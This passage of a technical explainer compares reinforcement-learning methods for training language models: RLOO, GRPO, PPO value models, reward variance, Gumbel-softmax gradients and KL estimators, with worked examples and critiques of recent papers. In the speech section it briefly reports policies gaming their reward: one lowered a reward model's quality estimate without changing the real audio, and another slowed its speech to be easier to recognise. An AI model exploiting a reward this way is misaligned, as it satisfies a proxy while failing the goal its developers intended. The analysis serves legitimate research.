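REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which Ahmadian and colleagues took from 2019 work by Kool and colleagues, gives response i the advantage

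Aᵢ = Rᵢ − (average reward of the other k − 1 responses)

where k is the number of responses to the prompt. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 for mathematical reasoning, uses

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose four responses to a maths problem earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1.

| Response | Reward | Average of the other three | RLOO advantage | GRPO advantage |
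| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Second | 0 | 2/3 | −2/3 | −1 |
| Third | 0 | 2/3 | −2/3 | −1 |
| Fourth | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |

For GRPO, the group's average reward and standard deviation are both 0.5, so each reward is one standard deviation from the average. Both methods give every token in a response the same advantage. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping and usually moves the KL penalty from the reward into the loss.

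RLOO's baseline does not depend on the response it is applied to, so it leaves the average gradient unchanged. A group average includes the response's own reward, which shrinks the average gradient to (k − 1)/k of its true size for a group of k responses, or three quarters for a group of four. The gradient's direction stays the same, so a slightly larger step makes up for the shrinkage.

Dividing by the standard deviation has a bigger effect. Rewards of 1.01, 1, 1 and 1.01 also give advantages of ±1, so a difference that may be only reward model error counts as much as the difference between right and wrong. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division.

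### What the simpler methods won

Ahmadian and colleagues compared the methods on Reddit summaries and on dialogues from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each model's output to a reference. The reference was a human-written summary for the Reddit data and the response people had preferred for the dialogues. "Vanilla policy gradient" is PPO with λ = 1 and no clipping or ratio, so it still has a learned baseline.

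| Method | Summaries, Pythia-6.9B | Dialogue, Pythia-6.9B | Dialogue, Llama-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| Vanilla policy gradient | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
| REINFORCE with a running average | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| RLOO, two responses per prompt | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% |
| RLOO, four responses per prompt | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% |

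REINFORCE with a running average is the fairest comparison with PPO, because RLOO also sampled more responses per prompt. REINFORCE beat PPO by 3 points on summaries and by 23 on dialogue with Llama. The 23-point gap is suspiciously large. PPO's responses on those dialogues averaged 16.5 tokens, while RLOO's averaged about 60, so this PPO run may have been weak. The team used no human judges and did not study over-optimisation.

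These experiments are now mainly of historical interest, but the field has moved in the direction their results supported. GRPO spread quickly after DeepSeek used it for its reasoning model R1 in 2025, and most open-source projects dropped the value model. Wolfe notes in *REINFORCE*, an explainer on these methods, that the coding company Cursor described using the simplest form, the basic policy gradient, for online training.

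### When a value model pays for itself

PPO's defenders blame its failures on how people trained the value model. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) studies long chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. It attributes PPO's failures there partly to the usual practice of starting the value model from the reward model, which biases its early predictions for partial text. It proposes training the value model on responses from a fixed supervised policy before reinforcement learning begins. *Reinforced MLLM* (2025), a survey, adds that the initial bias favours short outputs. This might also explain the 16.5-token responses in the 2024 comparison.

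The other repair concerns λ. Later versions of PPO bring it closer to 1 as the response gets longer, so that more of the final reward reaches the start directly:

λ = 1 − 1/(αH)

Here H is the length of the response in tokens and α is a constant. When H is 1,000 and α is 0.5, λ is 0.998, and the first token still gets about 14% of a surprise at the last token.

Even so, a value model can do harm early in training. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EVPO*, measured its usefulness by explained variance:

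EV = 1 − Var(reward − prediction) / Var(reward)

The value model is a better baseline than a constant when its explained variance (EV) is positive, and it adds more noise than it removes when EV is negative. In training on the puzzle game Sokoban, the value model was worse than a constant for roughly the first 150 steps. Adding artificial noise to a trained value model also made the policy worse, which shows that poor predictions cause the damage.

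PPO's advantage over GRPO depended on the task. With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, PPO beat GRPO by 31% to 16% on Sokoban, 61% to 23% on FrozenLake and 25% to 14% on a simulated shopping site. On competition maths with a 7-billion-parameter model, GRPO scored 37.9% and PPO 37.3%, a difference far too small to matter on 32 problems with 16 attempts each. Switching between the value model and the group average according to the sign of EV beat both methods on all four tasks.

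The most thorough comparison so far, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, covers more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. Its central idea is that a larger batch reduces noise but can't correct bias. The paper approximates how closely a batch's gradient points in the true direction, on a scale where 1 is perfect, as

c / √(1 + ν/B)

where B is the number of responses in the batch, ν measures the noise, and c is the best alignment that an unlimited batch could reach.

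As an invented example, suppose PPO has a c of 0.8 and a ν of 100, while GRPO has a c of 1 and a ν of 1,000. With 10 responses per batch, PPO's alignment is 0.24 and GRPO's is 0.10. Their alignments are equal at 1,500 responses. At 10,000, GRPO reaches 0.95, but value model errors limit PPO to 0.80.

The language model results followed this pattern. On maths problems with responses of up to 4,096 tokens, GRPO needed 256 responses per batch to match the version of PPO that relied least on its value model, and 1,024 to overtake the version that relied on it most. On long tasks in a computer terminal, with up to 65,536 tokens of context, PPO was ahead at 512 responses per batch and GRPO caught up only at 2,048. Once the two were level, GRPO needed less compute.

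This is limited evidence about ordinary PPO, because the value models could see information hidden from the policy, such as the reference answer in maths, and the terminal results come from one training run per setting. *Le Critique* (2026) also gives value models a reference solution or the scores of other responses to the same prompt. This is legitimate, since the value model is only needed during training, but such information doesn't exist for every task.

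GRPO's stability depends on settings that keep noise low. Melo, Abate and Gal (2025), in *Stabilizing Policy Gradients for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning*, note that typical runs use a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ or less and thousands of responses per update. When they raised the learning rate and reduced the batch size, GRPO collapsed. When they ignored the tokens that contributed most to abrupt changes, fewer than 8% of the total, training stayed stable and needed up to 30 times fewer samples than GRPO at its usual settings. So the noise is mild for a pre-trained model only if responses are short enough or batches are large enough.

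Ordinary value models may still fail to follow changes in value within a response, which is supposed to be the reason for using them. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) finds that they distinguish between responses but have this failing. If a response begins well and makes a fatal error near the end, the beginning should get credit. GRPO can't give it any, and such a value model would do little better. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) proposes a value model that writes out its reasoning before it predicts. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) attributes the instability on long reasoning to how people update the policy and reports that it lessens when each update is small and has low variance.

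### KL-regularised Q-learning

The value model can also be part of the policy's own loss. Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, start from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which multiplies the reference probability by an exponential of the reward. Applied to single tokens and solved for the reward, it gives

Q(s, a) = β log( π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s) ) + V(s)

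Q is the reward still to come if the policy writes token a after text s, before any penalty for that token. V is the value model's prediction for the text alone. Together, the policy and the value model already define a prediction for every token, and training makes it more accurate by minimizing the squared difference between Q and the reward that followed.

In the three-token example from the InstructGPT case, the second token had a log-ratio of 0.5, and V, the prediction before it, was 0.6. With β at 0.1, Q is 0.05 + 0.6 = 0.65. The score minus the penalty on the last token was 1.01, so Q was too low by 0.36. PPO computed the same number as the advantage for that token at λ = 1. Gradient descent on the squared error raises both the token's log-probability and V.

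Brown and colleagues prove that the method is equivalent to a modified PPO in which a KL penalty towards the previous policy replaces clipping. The proof assumes that each update fully minimises its loss. In their experiments they set this penalty to zero, so the algorithm they ran corresponds to PPO with neither clipping nor a penalty towards the previous policy.

With a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, the method matched PPO's reward on summaries and dialogue. GPT-4o mini judged its outputs better at every value of β, but with only 32 prompts per dataset and large uncertainty. Initial tests of λ suggested that relying on the value model's predictions helped, contrary to what Ahmadian and colleagues had found with PPO.

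### When every response scores the same

If four responses to a prompt all earn 1, or all earn 0, every advantage is zero under both RLOO and GRPO, so the prompt contributes no gradient apart from the KL penalty. If the policy solves a problem on 1% of attempts, 96% of groups of four contain no success, as do 85% of groups of sixteen.

In such cases the true gradient is small too. In the two-token model it equals p(1 − p), which is also the variance of the reward. More generally, subtracting the average reward doesn't change the gradient, so the gradient is the average of (r − average r) × ∇ log P. Its length can't exceed the standard deviation of the reward times the root-mean-square length of ∇ log P. A better baseline doesn't help here, because the true gradient is close to zero.

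*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a theorem about training time. Let v be the variance of the reward model's scores over the starting policy's responses, averaged over the training prompts. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to v^(−1/3), so dividing v by 1,000 makes this minimum ten times as long. The proof has to show that the higher derivatives are small as well as the initial gradient, because a gradient that starts small could otherwise grow quickly.

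An accurate reward model can have this problem. Suppose it ranks every pair of responses correctly but scores everything the policy is likely to write between 0.50 and 0.51, and uses the rest of its range for text the policy never produces. The variance of its scores on the policy's responses is then almost zero. Razin and colleagues prove that training with such a model can raise the true reward arbitrarily more slowly than training with one that ranks nearly every pair wrongly but scores one good response far above the rest. Their proof of this comparison assumes a policy with a separate logit for each response, which no real language model has.

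The theory also assumes exact gradients and steps proportional to them. Wei and colleagues point out that, in practice, optimisers such as AdamW make step size largely independent of gradient size. GRPO's division by the standard deviation likewise cancels a reward spread that is small but uniform. The experiments are therefore needed to show that reward variance matters in ordinary training.

For these, the team used ArmoRM, a public reward model, in place of true human preferences. They trained five reward models on pairs ranked by ArmoRM, varying the share of prompts for which the pairs came from the policy. They also made a version of ArmoRM that kept its rankings but moved the scores closer together. After putting all the rewards on a common scale, they used RLOO to train a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on each. The table leaves out two of the five trained reward models.

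| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own responses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 0.63 | 66% |
| Half on the policy's responses | 0.56 | 64% |
| None on the policy's responses | 0.31 | 59% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.26 | 100% |
| ArmoRM with squeezed scores | 0.11 | 100% |

The squeezed version raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. For the first couple of passes through the data, one learned reward model did better than ArmoRM, although ArmoRM defined the true reward. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the learned models and sometimes fell.

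After one pass, the correlation between reward variance and the gain in true reward was 0.83, compared with −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's own responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations rest on only a handful of reward models, one of them built to be accurate and slow. High variance alone was not enough in a further test with public reward models. The model with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score, but it was inaccurate, and the true reward did not rise to match. The best reward model also changed with the policy, because variance depends on what the policy tends to write.

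### Credit through attention

GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, yet it can train models to reason at length. Asadulaev and colleagues suggest that back-propagation already passes credit between tokens without a value model.

Ignoring clipping, GRPO maximises the sum over tokens of advantage times log-probability. To compute the probability of the fiftieth token, a transformer uses attention to read what it computed at the first 49 positions. Back-propagation from that token's term therefore runs back through attention and adjusts the processing of earlier text. The signal that reaches position t has the form

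signal at t = advantage × slope of token t's log-probability + signal at t + 1, carried back through attention

If text generation were smooth from beginning to end, one could differentiate the reward through the whole process, and the resulting signal would follow the same pattern. Its average would be the value gradient, the rate at which the expected future reward changes with the network's internal state. Real generation lacks one part of this signal, the path through the sampled token. The paper bounds the missing part at each step by

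C × √( H / log |V| )

where H is the entropy of the next-token distribution in nats, |V| is the size of the vocabulary and C depends on the embeddings. With GPT-2's vocabulary, the square root is 0.25 for an even choice between two tokens and 0.07 when one of two tokens has probability 0.99. The paper concludes that the loss is small for pre-trained models, which are fairly sure of most tokens.

Much of the argument depends on a continuous relaxation, which replaces tokens with quantities that can change by small amounts. The step that equates GRPO's update with a pathwise gradient assumes a smooth reward and a policy that adds noise to a real-valued action, as in the earlier robot motor example. The entropy bound uses a smooth substitute for sampling, and the main theorem compares GRPO's signal with that of the relaxed process. Only the claim that gradients flow between positions through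 attention holds exactly for an ordinary language model.

Even that part needs correcting, because the argument can apply only to lower layers. The paper defines its signal at the network's last layer, but in its own equations each layer takes input only from the layer below. No later position uses the last layer's output, so attention carries nothing back to it. The missing path is also not a fault in GRPO's gradient, because the score-function estimator is correct on average without it. Attention does carry back the effect of earlier processing on the probabilities of the tokens that happened to follow, but this effect is multiplied by the shared advantage, so it can't show which of those tokens earned the reward.

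Asadulaev and colleagues tested a prediction about when reinforcement learning helps most. The predicted gain is the strength of the usable signal multiplied by the "reachable headroom", which is zero if all responses score the same and grows roughly in proportion to the reward variance when that variance is small. They took 20 checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B, an open model, from different points in its pre-training. Each checkpoint had to copy a label (A, B, C or D), and the reward was the probability it gave to the correct one. This let the team compute the true gradient and compare the entropy bound with the measured gap.

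After 10 to 30 GRPO updates, the rank correlation between the predicted and actual gains was about 0.60. Combining the prediction with each checkpoint's starting reward gave a correlation of 0.73 with its final reward. Since the answer is a single token, the task hardly tests credit assignment within long responses.

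## The GRADE experiment: sending the reward's gradient through relaxed tokens

PPO, RLOO and GRPO use only the value of the reward. A neural reward model also has a gradient at every token, but that gradient can't pass through the sampling step to the policy. In *GRADE*, Nel (2026) tried to get it through by replacing each sampled token during training with a relaxed token that can vary smoothly. The method needs no value model, advantages or score-function estimate.

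### Moving the randomness outside the network

The pathwise estimator needs randomness that doesn't depend on the weights. For tokens, the Gumbel-max trick provides it. For every token in the vocabulary, the program draws a random number u between 0 and 1, computes the noise

g = −ln(−ln u)

and adds it to that token's logit. It then outputs the token with the largest total.

With logits of 2, 1 and 0 for the three-token vocabulary and random numbers of 0.3, 0.8 and 0.5, the noise is −0.19, 1.50 and 0.37. The totals are then 1.81, 2.50 and 0.37, so the program outputs the second token. Over many draws, it outputs the three tokens 67%, 24% and 9% of the time, matching their softmax probabilities. This happens because −ln u behaves like a random waiting time with an average of 1. Dividing each token's wait by e to the power of its logit gives a wait whose rate is that power, and the token with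 the shortest resulting wait has the largest total. Each token's probability of having the shortest wait is proportional to its rate, which gives the softmax probabilities.

The noise no longer depends on the model's weights, but the output still jumps as those weights change, because sampling picks only the token with the largest total. The Gumbel-softmax relaxation replaces this choice with a softmax of the totals divided by a temperature τ, which gives each token a share that changes smoothly with the logits. At τ = 1, the totals above become shares of 0.31, 0.62 and 0.07. At τ = 2 they become 0.35, 0.49 and 0.17, and at τ = 0.1 the second token's share is 99.9%.

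A network can take such a mixture as input because its first step is a multiplication by the embedding matrix. The program adds 31% of the first token's embedding, 62% of the second's and 7% of the third's, instead of looking up a single token's embedding. The policy takes this sum, called a soft embedding, as input for the next position, and the reward model takes it as part of the response. Every step from the score back to the policy's weights then has a derivative.

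The temperature controls the tradeoff between bias and noise. In the two-token model with rewards of 1 and 0, let the reward of a mixture be the weight on A. The true slope at θ = 0 is 0.25.

| Temperature | Average estimate | Noise of one estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.59 |

At a high temperature the mixture changes little with θ, so the estimate is steady but too small. At a low temperature the mixture is nearly always a single token, and the derivative is nearly zero unless the two totals almost tie, in which case it can reach 2.5. The estimate is then right on average but depends on these rare near-ties, just as the estimate in the two-token model depended on rare switches when the program changed θ slightly. The score-function estimate has a noise of 0.25 on the same problem, or zero with the right baseline.

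### Real tokens forwards, mixtures backwards

A reward model trained on text has never seen a mixture, and its score for one may mean little. The straight-through estimator avoids this by giving the reward model a real token and using the mixture only for the gradient. The program computes

output = hard token − frozen copy of the mixture + mixture

In the forward pass, the two mixtures cancel, leaving the real token. In the backward pass, the hard token and the frozen copy count as constants, so the gradient flows through the remaining mixture. The Gumbel version, which Nel recommends, uses the noisy mixture above, while the plain version uses the softmax probabilities themselves.

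The price is a bias that can point the wrong way. Let w be the weight on token A, and compare two reward functions:

r₁(w) = w and r₂(w) = w + 4w(1 − w)

Both r₁ and r₂ give 1 for A (w = 1) and 0 for B (w = 0), so they give the same score to every text the two-token model can write. They differ only on mixtures of A and B. An even mixture scores 0.5 under r₁ and 1.5 under r₂.

At p = 0.8, the true slope is p(1 − p), or 0.16, for both. The plain straight-through estimate is the slope of the reward at the sampled token, multiplied by 0.16. The slope of r₁ is 1 everywhere, so the estimate is always right. The slope of r₂ is 5 − 8w, which is −3 at A and 5 at B. The estimate is therefore −0.48 when the model draws A and 0.80 when it draws B, and its average is

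0.8 × (−0.48) + 0.2 × 0.80 = −0.22

Training on this estimate makes A less likely, even though A is the only token with a reward. The average estimate changes sign at p = 0.625, so the policy would settle there and still produce the unrewarded token 37.5% of the time. More samples wouldn't help, because the average itself is wrong. If the extra term had the opposite sign, a policy that started below p = 0.375 would stop producing A altogether.

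Human comparisons can't rule out a function like r₂, because people compare only real texts. The Bradley–Terry loss doesn't constrain the reward model's values between tokens.

The bias arises because the estimator takes the reward's slope at one token and assumes the reward continues in a straight line to the others. Wang and Bui describe a correction called ReinMax, whose average estimate uses the slopes at both tokens. For r₂ these average to (−3 + 5)/2 = 1, the true difference in reward, so the bias disappears here. But if the reward is the cube of w, the slopes are 3 and 0, and their average of 1.5 is 50% more than the true difference. Lowering the temperature of the Gumbel straight-through version leads to the same 1.5. ReinMax is also noisier, with a standard deviation of 7.4 against 2.7 for the plain estimator in a small network with discrete codes. Another method, REBAR, keeps the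 score-function estimate and uses the relaxation only to cancel some of its noise.

*Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (2026) describes the same dilemma for models that fill in a text in parallel, where soft inputs make the reward unreliable and hard inputs make the gradient inaccurate. It measures the mismatch between the two kinds of input by the distance between their embeddings, which is small when the model puts nearly all its probability on one token.

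### What the reward model and the hardware must allow

Nel's method needs a reward that back-propagation can differentiate. A sentiment classifier qualifies, but a program that runs code against tests does not.

The reward model must also use the policy's vocabulary. A mixture is a list of weights on the policy's tokens, and the reward model can turn it into an embedding only if its embedding table has a matching row for each token. With ordinary text, a program can decode the response and retokenize it for any reward model.

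Relaxed tokens also need more memory. In PPO, the policy generates a response without storing anything for back-propagation. Once the tokens are fixed, a single parallel pass over the text gives all the log-probabilities and their gradients. With relaxed tokens, each input depends on the output before it, so the program must keep or recompute the intermediate results for the entire generation. Nel reduced the memory by mixing only the 256 most likely tokens at each step and by recomputing intermediate results during the backward pass. The gradient also has a long way to travel. In a network of 36 layers, a gradient passing back through 64 tokens can cross more than 2,300 layers. If it grew by 10% at each token, it would be about 450 times as large by the time it reached the start.

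### The experiment

The task was to continue film reviews positively. The policy was Qwen3-4B, and Nel trained only small matrices added to it (LoRA adapters). The reward model had the same architecture and vocabulary, with a new final classifier trained on 5,000 labelled reviews. Prompts were the opening sentences of other reviews, and each continuation had at most 64 tokens. Each method ran for 250 training steps with 16 responses per step and a β of 0.1. Nel then scored each final policy on 25,000 unseen prompts.

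| Method | Test reward | Best validation reward | Reported "gradient variance" | Training time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRADE, straight-through | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.003 | 2 hours |
| REINFORCE | 0.617 | 0.654 | 0.050 | 1 hour |
| GRADE, plain relaxation | 0.590 | 0.587 | 68.44 | 2 hours |
| PPO | 0.510 | 0.573 | Not given | 1.5 hours |

Nel concludes that the straight-through version is simpler, more stable and more effective than reinforcement learning. The experiment shows that a reward gradient can pass through 64 generated tokens and raise the reward, which was not obvious, but it is much weaker evidence that the method beats PPO or REINFORCE.

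The largest problem is the KL divergence. The straight-through policy ended 10 to 12 nats from the reference model, while REINFORCE stayed near zero. At a β of 0.1, the penalty for that divergence is 1.0 to 1.2 points, more than the whole reward. GRADE's straight-through policy therefore did worse than REINFORCE on the penalised objective that all four methods were supposed to maximise, scoring about −0.3 against 0.6.

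The straight-through policy also moved much further from the reference model than its score required. Since the REINFORCE policy had barely moved, the reference model probably scored around 0.6 as well. If the reference model wrote a clearly positive continuation 60% of the time, a policy that wrote only those continuations would have a KL of ln(1/0.6), or 0.51 nats, and would score close to 1. The straight-through policy's KL was about twenty times as large, and it scored 0.763. Nel attributes the large KL to stable gradients that permit bigger updates, but it could equally be drift that the penalty failed to stop. The same classifier provided both the training reward and the test scores, so the scores can't show whether the reviews still read well.

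The other methods had little chance to do well. Each policy was trained on 4,000 responses in total, compared with 256,000 for InstructGPT. Batches of 16 are very small for a score-function estimator, and PPO also had to train a value model in the same 250 steps. PPO's settings made learning harder still, because with λ at 0.95 and a discount of 0.99 per token, only about 2% of a prediction error at the end of a 64-token response reaches the first token directly. All four methods used the same learning rate.

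The claim of "over 14×" lower variance has a simpler fault. The results table labels 0.003 and 0.050 as variances, but the text calls them standard deviations. If they are standard deviations, the variances differ by a factor of about 200. If they are variances, the standard deviations differ by a factor of about 4. Neither ratio shows which estimator is better without the average size of the gradient, because a gradient that is 14 times smaller everywhere also has a standard deviation 14 times smaller.

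Nel also states a proposition that, under mild conditions on the reward, the Gumbel-softmax estimator never has higher variance than REINFORCE. The two-token model is a counterexample. Its reward is linear, but at a temperature of 0.1 the relaxed estimate has a noise of 0.59, compared with 0.25 for REINFORCE without a baseline. The next proposition, that variance rises as the temperature falls, already suggests a conflict, since REINFORCE doesn't use this temperature. In the experiment, plain relaxation had exploding gradients, with norms sometimes above 200.

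The high temperature may have contributed to the poor result for plain relaxation. Nel planned to lower it from 2.0 to 0.5 over 2,000 steps, but training stopped after 250, with the temperature still at about 1.8. The networks therefore received heavily mixed tokens throughout training. The plain version scored about 0.35 on these mixtures in training and 0.59 on real text in the test, so the reward model evidently scored the two kinds of input quite differently.

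Nel takes the straight-through policy's higher score on the test than in validation as a sign of good generalisation. A more likely explanation is that validation was run every 100 steps and the test at step 250, when the reward was still rising. The significance tests compare rewards from the last fifth of training, so they don't measure how much a different random seed would have changed the ranking.

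### Using the gradient to suggest better text

The straight-through estimator is biased because it relies on the reward's slope to predict the effect of other tokens. *Cross-Entropy Games and Frost Training* (Renard, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) uses the slope to suggest edits and then checks each one.

Their method starts with ordinary sampled responses. One backward pass through the reward model predicts the score of every possible one-token replacement:

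predicted score = current score + slope × (new token's vector − old token's vector)

The program first rules out any token that the policy gives a probability below 1 in 10,000. It then computes exact scores for the remaining replacements with the highest predicted scores. If the best edit of a response scores higher than the original, it replaces the original in the GRPO group. In the r₂ example, a response of A has a score of 1 and a slope of −3, so the predicted score for B is 1 + (−3) × (−1) = 4. B's exact score is 0, so the program discards the edit.

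Renard and colleagues tested this on stories with a gap of 24 tokens, which the policy had to bridge with only eight. The reward was the log-probability that a frozen copy of Qwen3-14B gave to the completed text. Frost training with four samples and four edits per prompt used as many forward passes through the reward model as GRPO with eight samples, plus one backward pass. Over five seeds, its average reward was about the same as GRPO's, but its best of eight attempts was consistently better. In a check on 30 prompts, all eight GRPO samples earned the same reward on 19, which left no advantage to learn from, while no Frost group had identical rewards. On 19 prompts, GRPO's best answer merely repeated the story's opening.

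The update is still biased, as the paper acknowledges, because the score-function estimator assumes that responses come from the policy, and the edited ones don't. But an error in the slope can only waste a candidate or miss a good one. Unlike in straight-through estimation, it can't make a bad response score highly.

The gradient can also improve a response without training the policy. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Value Gradient Flow*, sample a few responses from the supervised model, move them in embedding space towards higher reward, and convert them back into tokens. The number and size of the moves, rather than a KL penalty, limit how far a response can get from its starting point. With 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia models, GPT-4 preferred the resulting Reddit summaries to the reference summaries 68% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO and 58% for choosing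 the best of several samples. On dialogue, the figures were 59%, 46% and 49%. Because the policy's weights don't change, every new response needs its own search.

*∇-Reasoner* (2026) also searches while the model answers, using straight-through Gumbel-softmax gradients. According to the paper, maximising the reward alone can move the response away from the kind of text that the reward model scores reliably.

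### Using the gradient to divide credit

A reward's gradient can also indicate which tokens mattered to a verdict. In *Grad2Reward*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) ask a frozen copy of the starting policy whether a response meets a written criterion, and it answers True or False. They differentiate the log-probability of that verdict with respect to each token's embedding, then multiply the gradient by the embedding to get the token's attribution. A softmax over the attributions gives each token's share of the reward. If three tokens have attributions of 2, 1 and 0, and a True verdict is worth 1, then at a temperature of 1 their rewards are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

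Training uses a form of GRPO in which a token's return is the sum of its own reward and all later ones. The returns here are 1, 0.33 and 0.09. No gradient runs from the judge to the policy, so the judge can have any vocabulary and the policy can generate text normally. On research questions, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 68.9 with this method and 65.9 with GRPO on whole-response rewards. A larger model that took no part in training graded the answers.

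The method has its own bias. Counting only later rewards is safe when a token can't affect earlier rewards, but here it can. The judge's verdict depends on the whole response, so a final sentence that changes the verdict from True to False also removes the rewards of every token before it. The method doesn't count that loss against the final sentence.

### Speech, where the relaxation has worked

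The best evidence for training through relaxed tokens comes from speech synthesis. In many recent systems, a language model converts text into speech tokens, and other networks turn those tokens into audio. Gao, Du and Zhang (2025), in *Differentiable Reward Optimization for LLM based TTS system*, trained a recogniser to recover the text from the speech tokens. Their method, DiffRO, uses the log-probability that the recogniser gives to the correct text as the reward, and passes the reward's gradient to the language model through straight-through Gumbel-softmax tokens.

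DiffRO cut the errors of CosyVoice 2, an open speech model from Alibaba, on a Chinese test from 1.56% to 0.78% of the units the test counts as words. In English, the rate fell from 2.75% to 1.89%. Starting from a version fine-tuned on particular speakers, DiffRO reached 2.57% in English, compared with 3.28% for direct preference optimisation. *CosyVoice 3* (2025) used the method with a KL penalty in a larger system, and *HPRO* (2026) extends it to emotional speech.

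Speech generation meets the conditions unusually well. The correct text is known, so a differentiable recogniser is a sensible reward. The recogniser takes speech tokens as input, which solves the vocabulary problem and avoids producing audio for every sample. The formula conditions each relaxed token on ordinary earlier tokens, so the gradient doesn't have to pass back through the whole generation, but it misses a token's effect on later choices.

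Even here, the policy can score well on the reward model without producing the intended result. In one test, Gao and colleagues set a target audio quality of 2 on a five-level scale. The reward model's estimate from the tokens fell from 3.82 to 2.20, but the measured quality of the finished audio hardly changed, from 3.84 to 3.77. The later networks had been trained on clean recordings, so they removed the noise that the language model had learned to produce.

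Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) compared DiffRO directly with GRPO in *Explore the Reinforcement Learning for the LLM based ASR and TTS system*, again on CosyVoice 2 and with β at 0.1.

| Method | Chinese errors | English errors | Speaker similarity, Chinese |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before reinforcement learning | 4.28% | 6.07% | 77.6 |
| GRPO | 3.71% | 5.97% | 77.3 |
| DiffRO | 3.42% | 5.69% | 77.0 |
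| Both, with filtering | 3.38% | 5.40% | 76.7 |
| Both, with filtering and a reward for normal duration | 3.33% | 5.28% | 77.4 |

DiffRO made fewer errors than GRPO but lost slightly more of the speaker's voice. GRPO deteriorated quickly after about 1,500 steps, while DiffRO remained stable. Adding the two losses gave worse results than using either alone, because some samples repeated tokens endlessly and the reward's gradient on those samples was harmful. Restricting DiffRO to samples with a positive advantage solved this problem. The duration reward, a rule about length that GRPO can use without a derivative, stopped the model from slowing its speech to make it easier to recognise.

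### Why large text models still learn from samples

Rewards for images and speech are differentiable more often than rewards for text, but not always. *Gradient-Free Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Generative Models* (2026) describes methods that differentiate a reward through an image generator, then turns to protein design, where the reward comes from a chain of programs with no usable gradient. Many of the most useful rewards for text also lack a usable gradient. *NeuroMAS* (2026), which trains several language models to work together, gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer or code that passes its tests and 0 otherwise, so it uses the score-function estimator.

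Sampling also takes fewer computing resources. Zekri and Boullé (2025) note in *Fine-Tuning Discrete Diffusion Models with Policy Gradient Methods* that the Gumbel-softmax route takes a great deal of memory at scale. Large training systems also generate text in specialised engines such as vLLM and SGLang, which are fast partly because they don't store what back-propagation would need. GRPO needs only tokens from the engine, and *Training a Compact, Strong, and Realistic Text-to-Speech Model* (2026) describes it as now common for training language models after pre-training.

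These pressures are strong when a model reasons at length. In "soft thinking", a model reasons in soft embeddings and writes only its answer in real tokens, so no discrete sampling blocks the gradient through the reasoning. *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (2025) notes that back-propagating through all of the reasoning is possible in principle but has severe computational limits. The paper instead adds random noise to the embeddings and uses reinforcement learning.

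*SofT-GRPO* (Zheng, Gu and colleagues, 2026) does the same with Gumbel noise. The Gumbel-softmax produces the mixtures, but the update is still a score-function estimate, in which the advantage multiplies the gradient of the noise's log-density. No gradient passes through the reward, so the reward can be a simple check of the answer. Across three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, average accuracy on maths problems was a negligible 0.13 percentage points higher than with ordinary GRPO, while the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts was 2.19 points higher. The mixtures had to stay close to real tokens for this to work. Zheng and colleagues used a temperature of 0.1, and when they raised it to 0.25, the KL divergence from the reference model grew sharply and training collapsed.

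## Four ways to compute the penalty, compared on Qwen and Llama models

Like the expected reward, the exact KL penalty is a sum over every possible response, so programs estimate it from responses sampled from the policy. The KL divergence is the average log-ratio over the policy's own responses, so changing the weights changes both the log-ratio of each response and how often it is sampled. Automatic differentiation, the software that carries out back-propagation, treats the sampled tokens as fixed and therefore accounts only for the change in the log-ratios. As a result, differentiating a correct estimate of the penalty can give the wrong gradient.

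Summing over the vocabulary to get an exact value at a single position is feasible but takes a lot of memory. Zhang and Ba (2026) point out in *EMA Policy Gradient* that the program must store all the logits from both models at every position. For 256 responses of 1,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 150,000, this takes about 77 GB per model at 2 bytes per number. An estimate from the sampled token alone needs only one probability per position from each model.

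### Three estimates of the same distance

Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, a blog post, compared three estimates that use only the sampled outcome. Let w be the reference model's probability for the sample divided by the policy's. Then

k1 = −log w

k2 = ½ (log w)²

k3 = w − 1 − log w

k1 is the log-ratio from the definition of the KL divergence, so it is right on average, but it is noisy and often negative. k3 adds w − 1, which works like a baseline. Over the policy's samples, w averages 1, so the addition averages zero. It also tends to be high when k1 is low, which cancels some of the noise, and it keeps k3 from ever being negative. k2 is never negative either, but its average is not exactly the KL divergence.

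For the earlier policy of (0.5, 0.5) and reference model of (0.9, 0.1), w is 1.8 for the first token and 0.2 for the second.

| Estimate | First token | Second token | Average | Noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| k1 | −0.59 | 1.61 | 0.51 | 1.10 |
| k2 | 0.17 | 1.30 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
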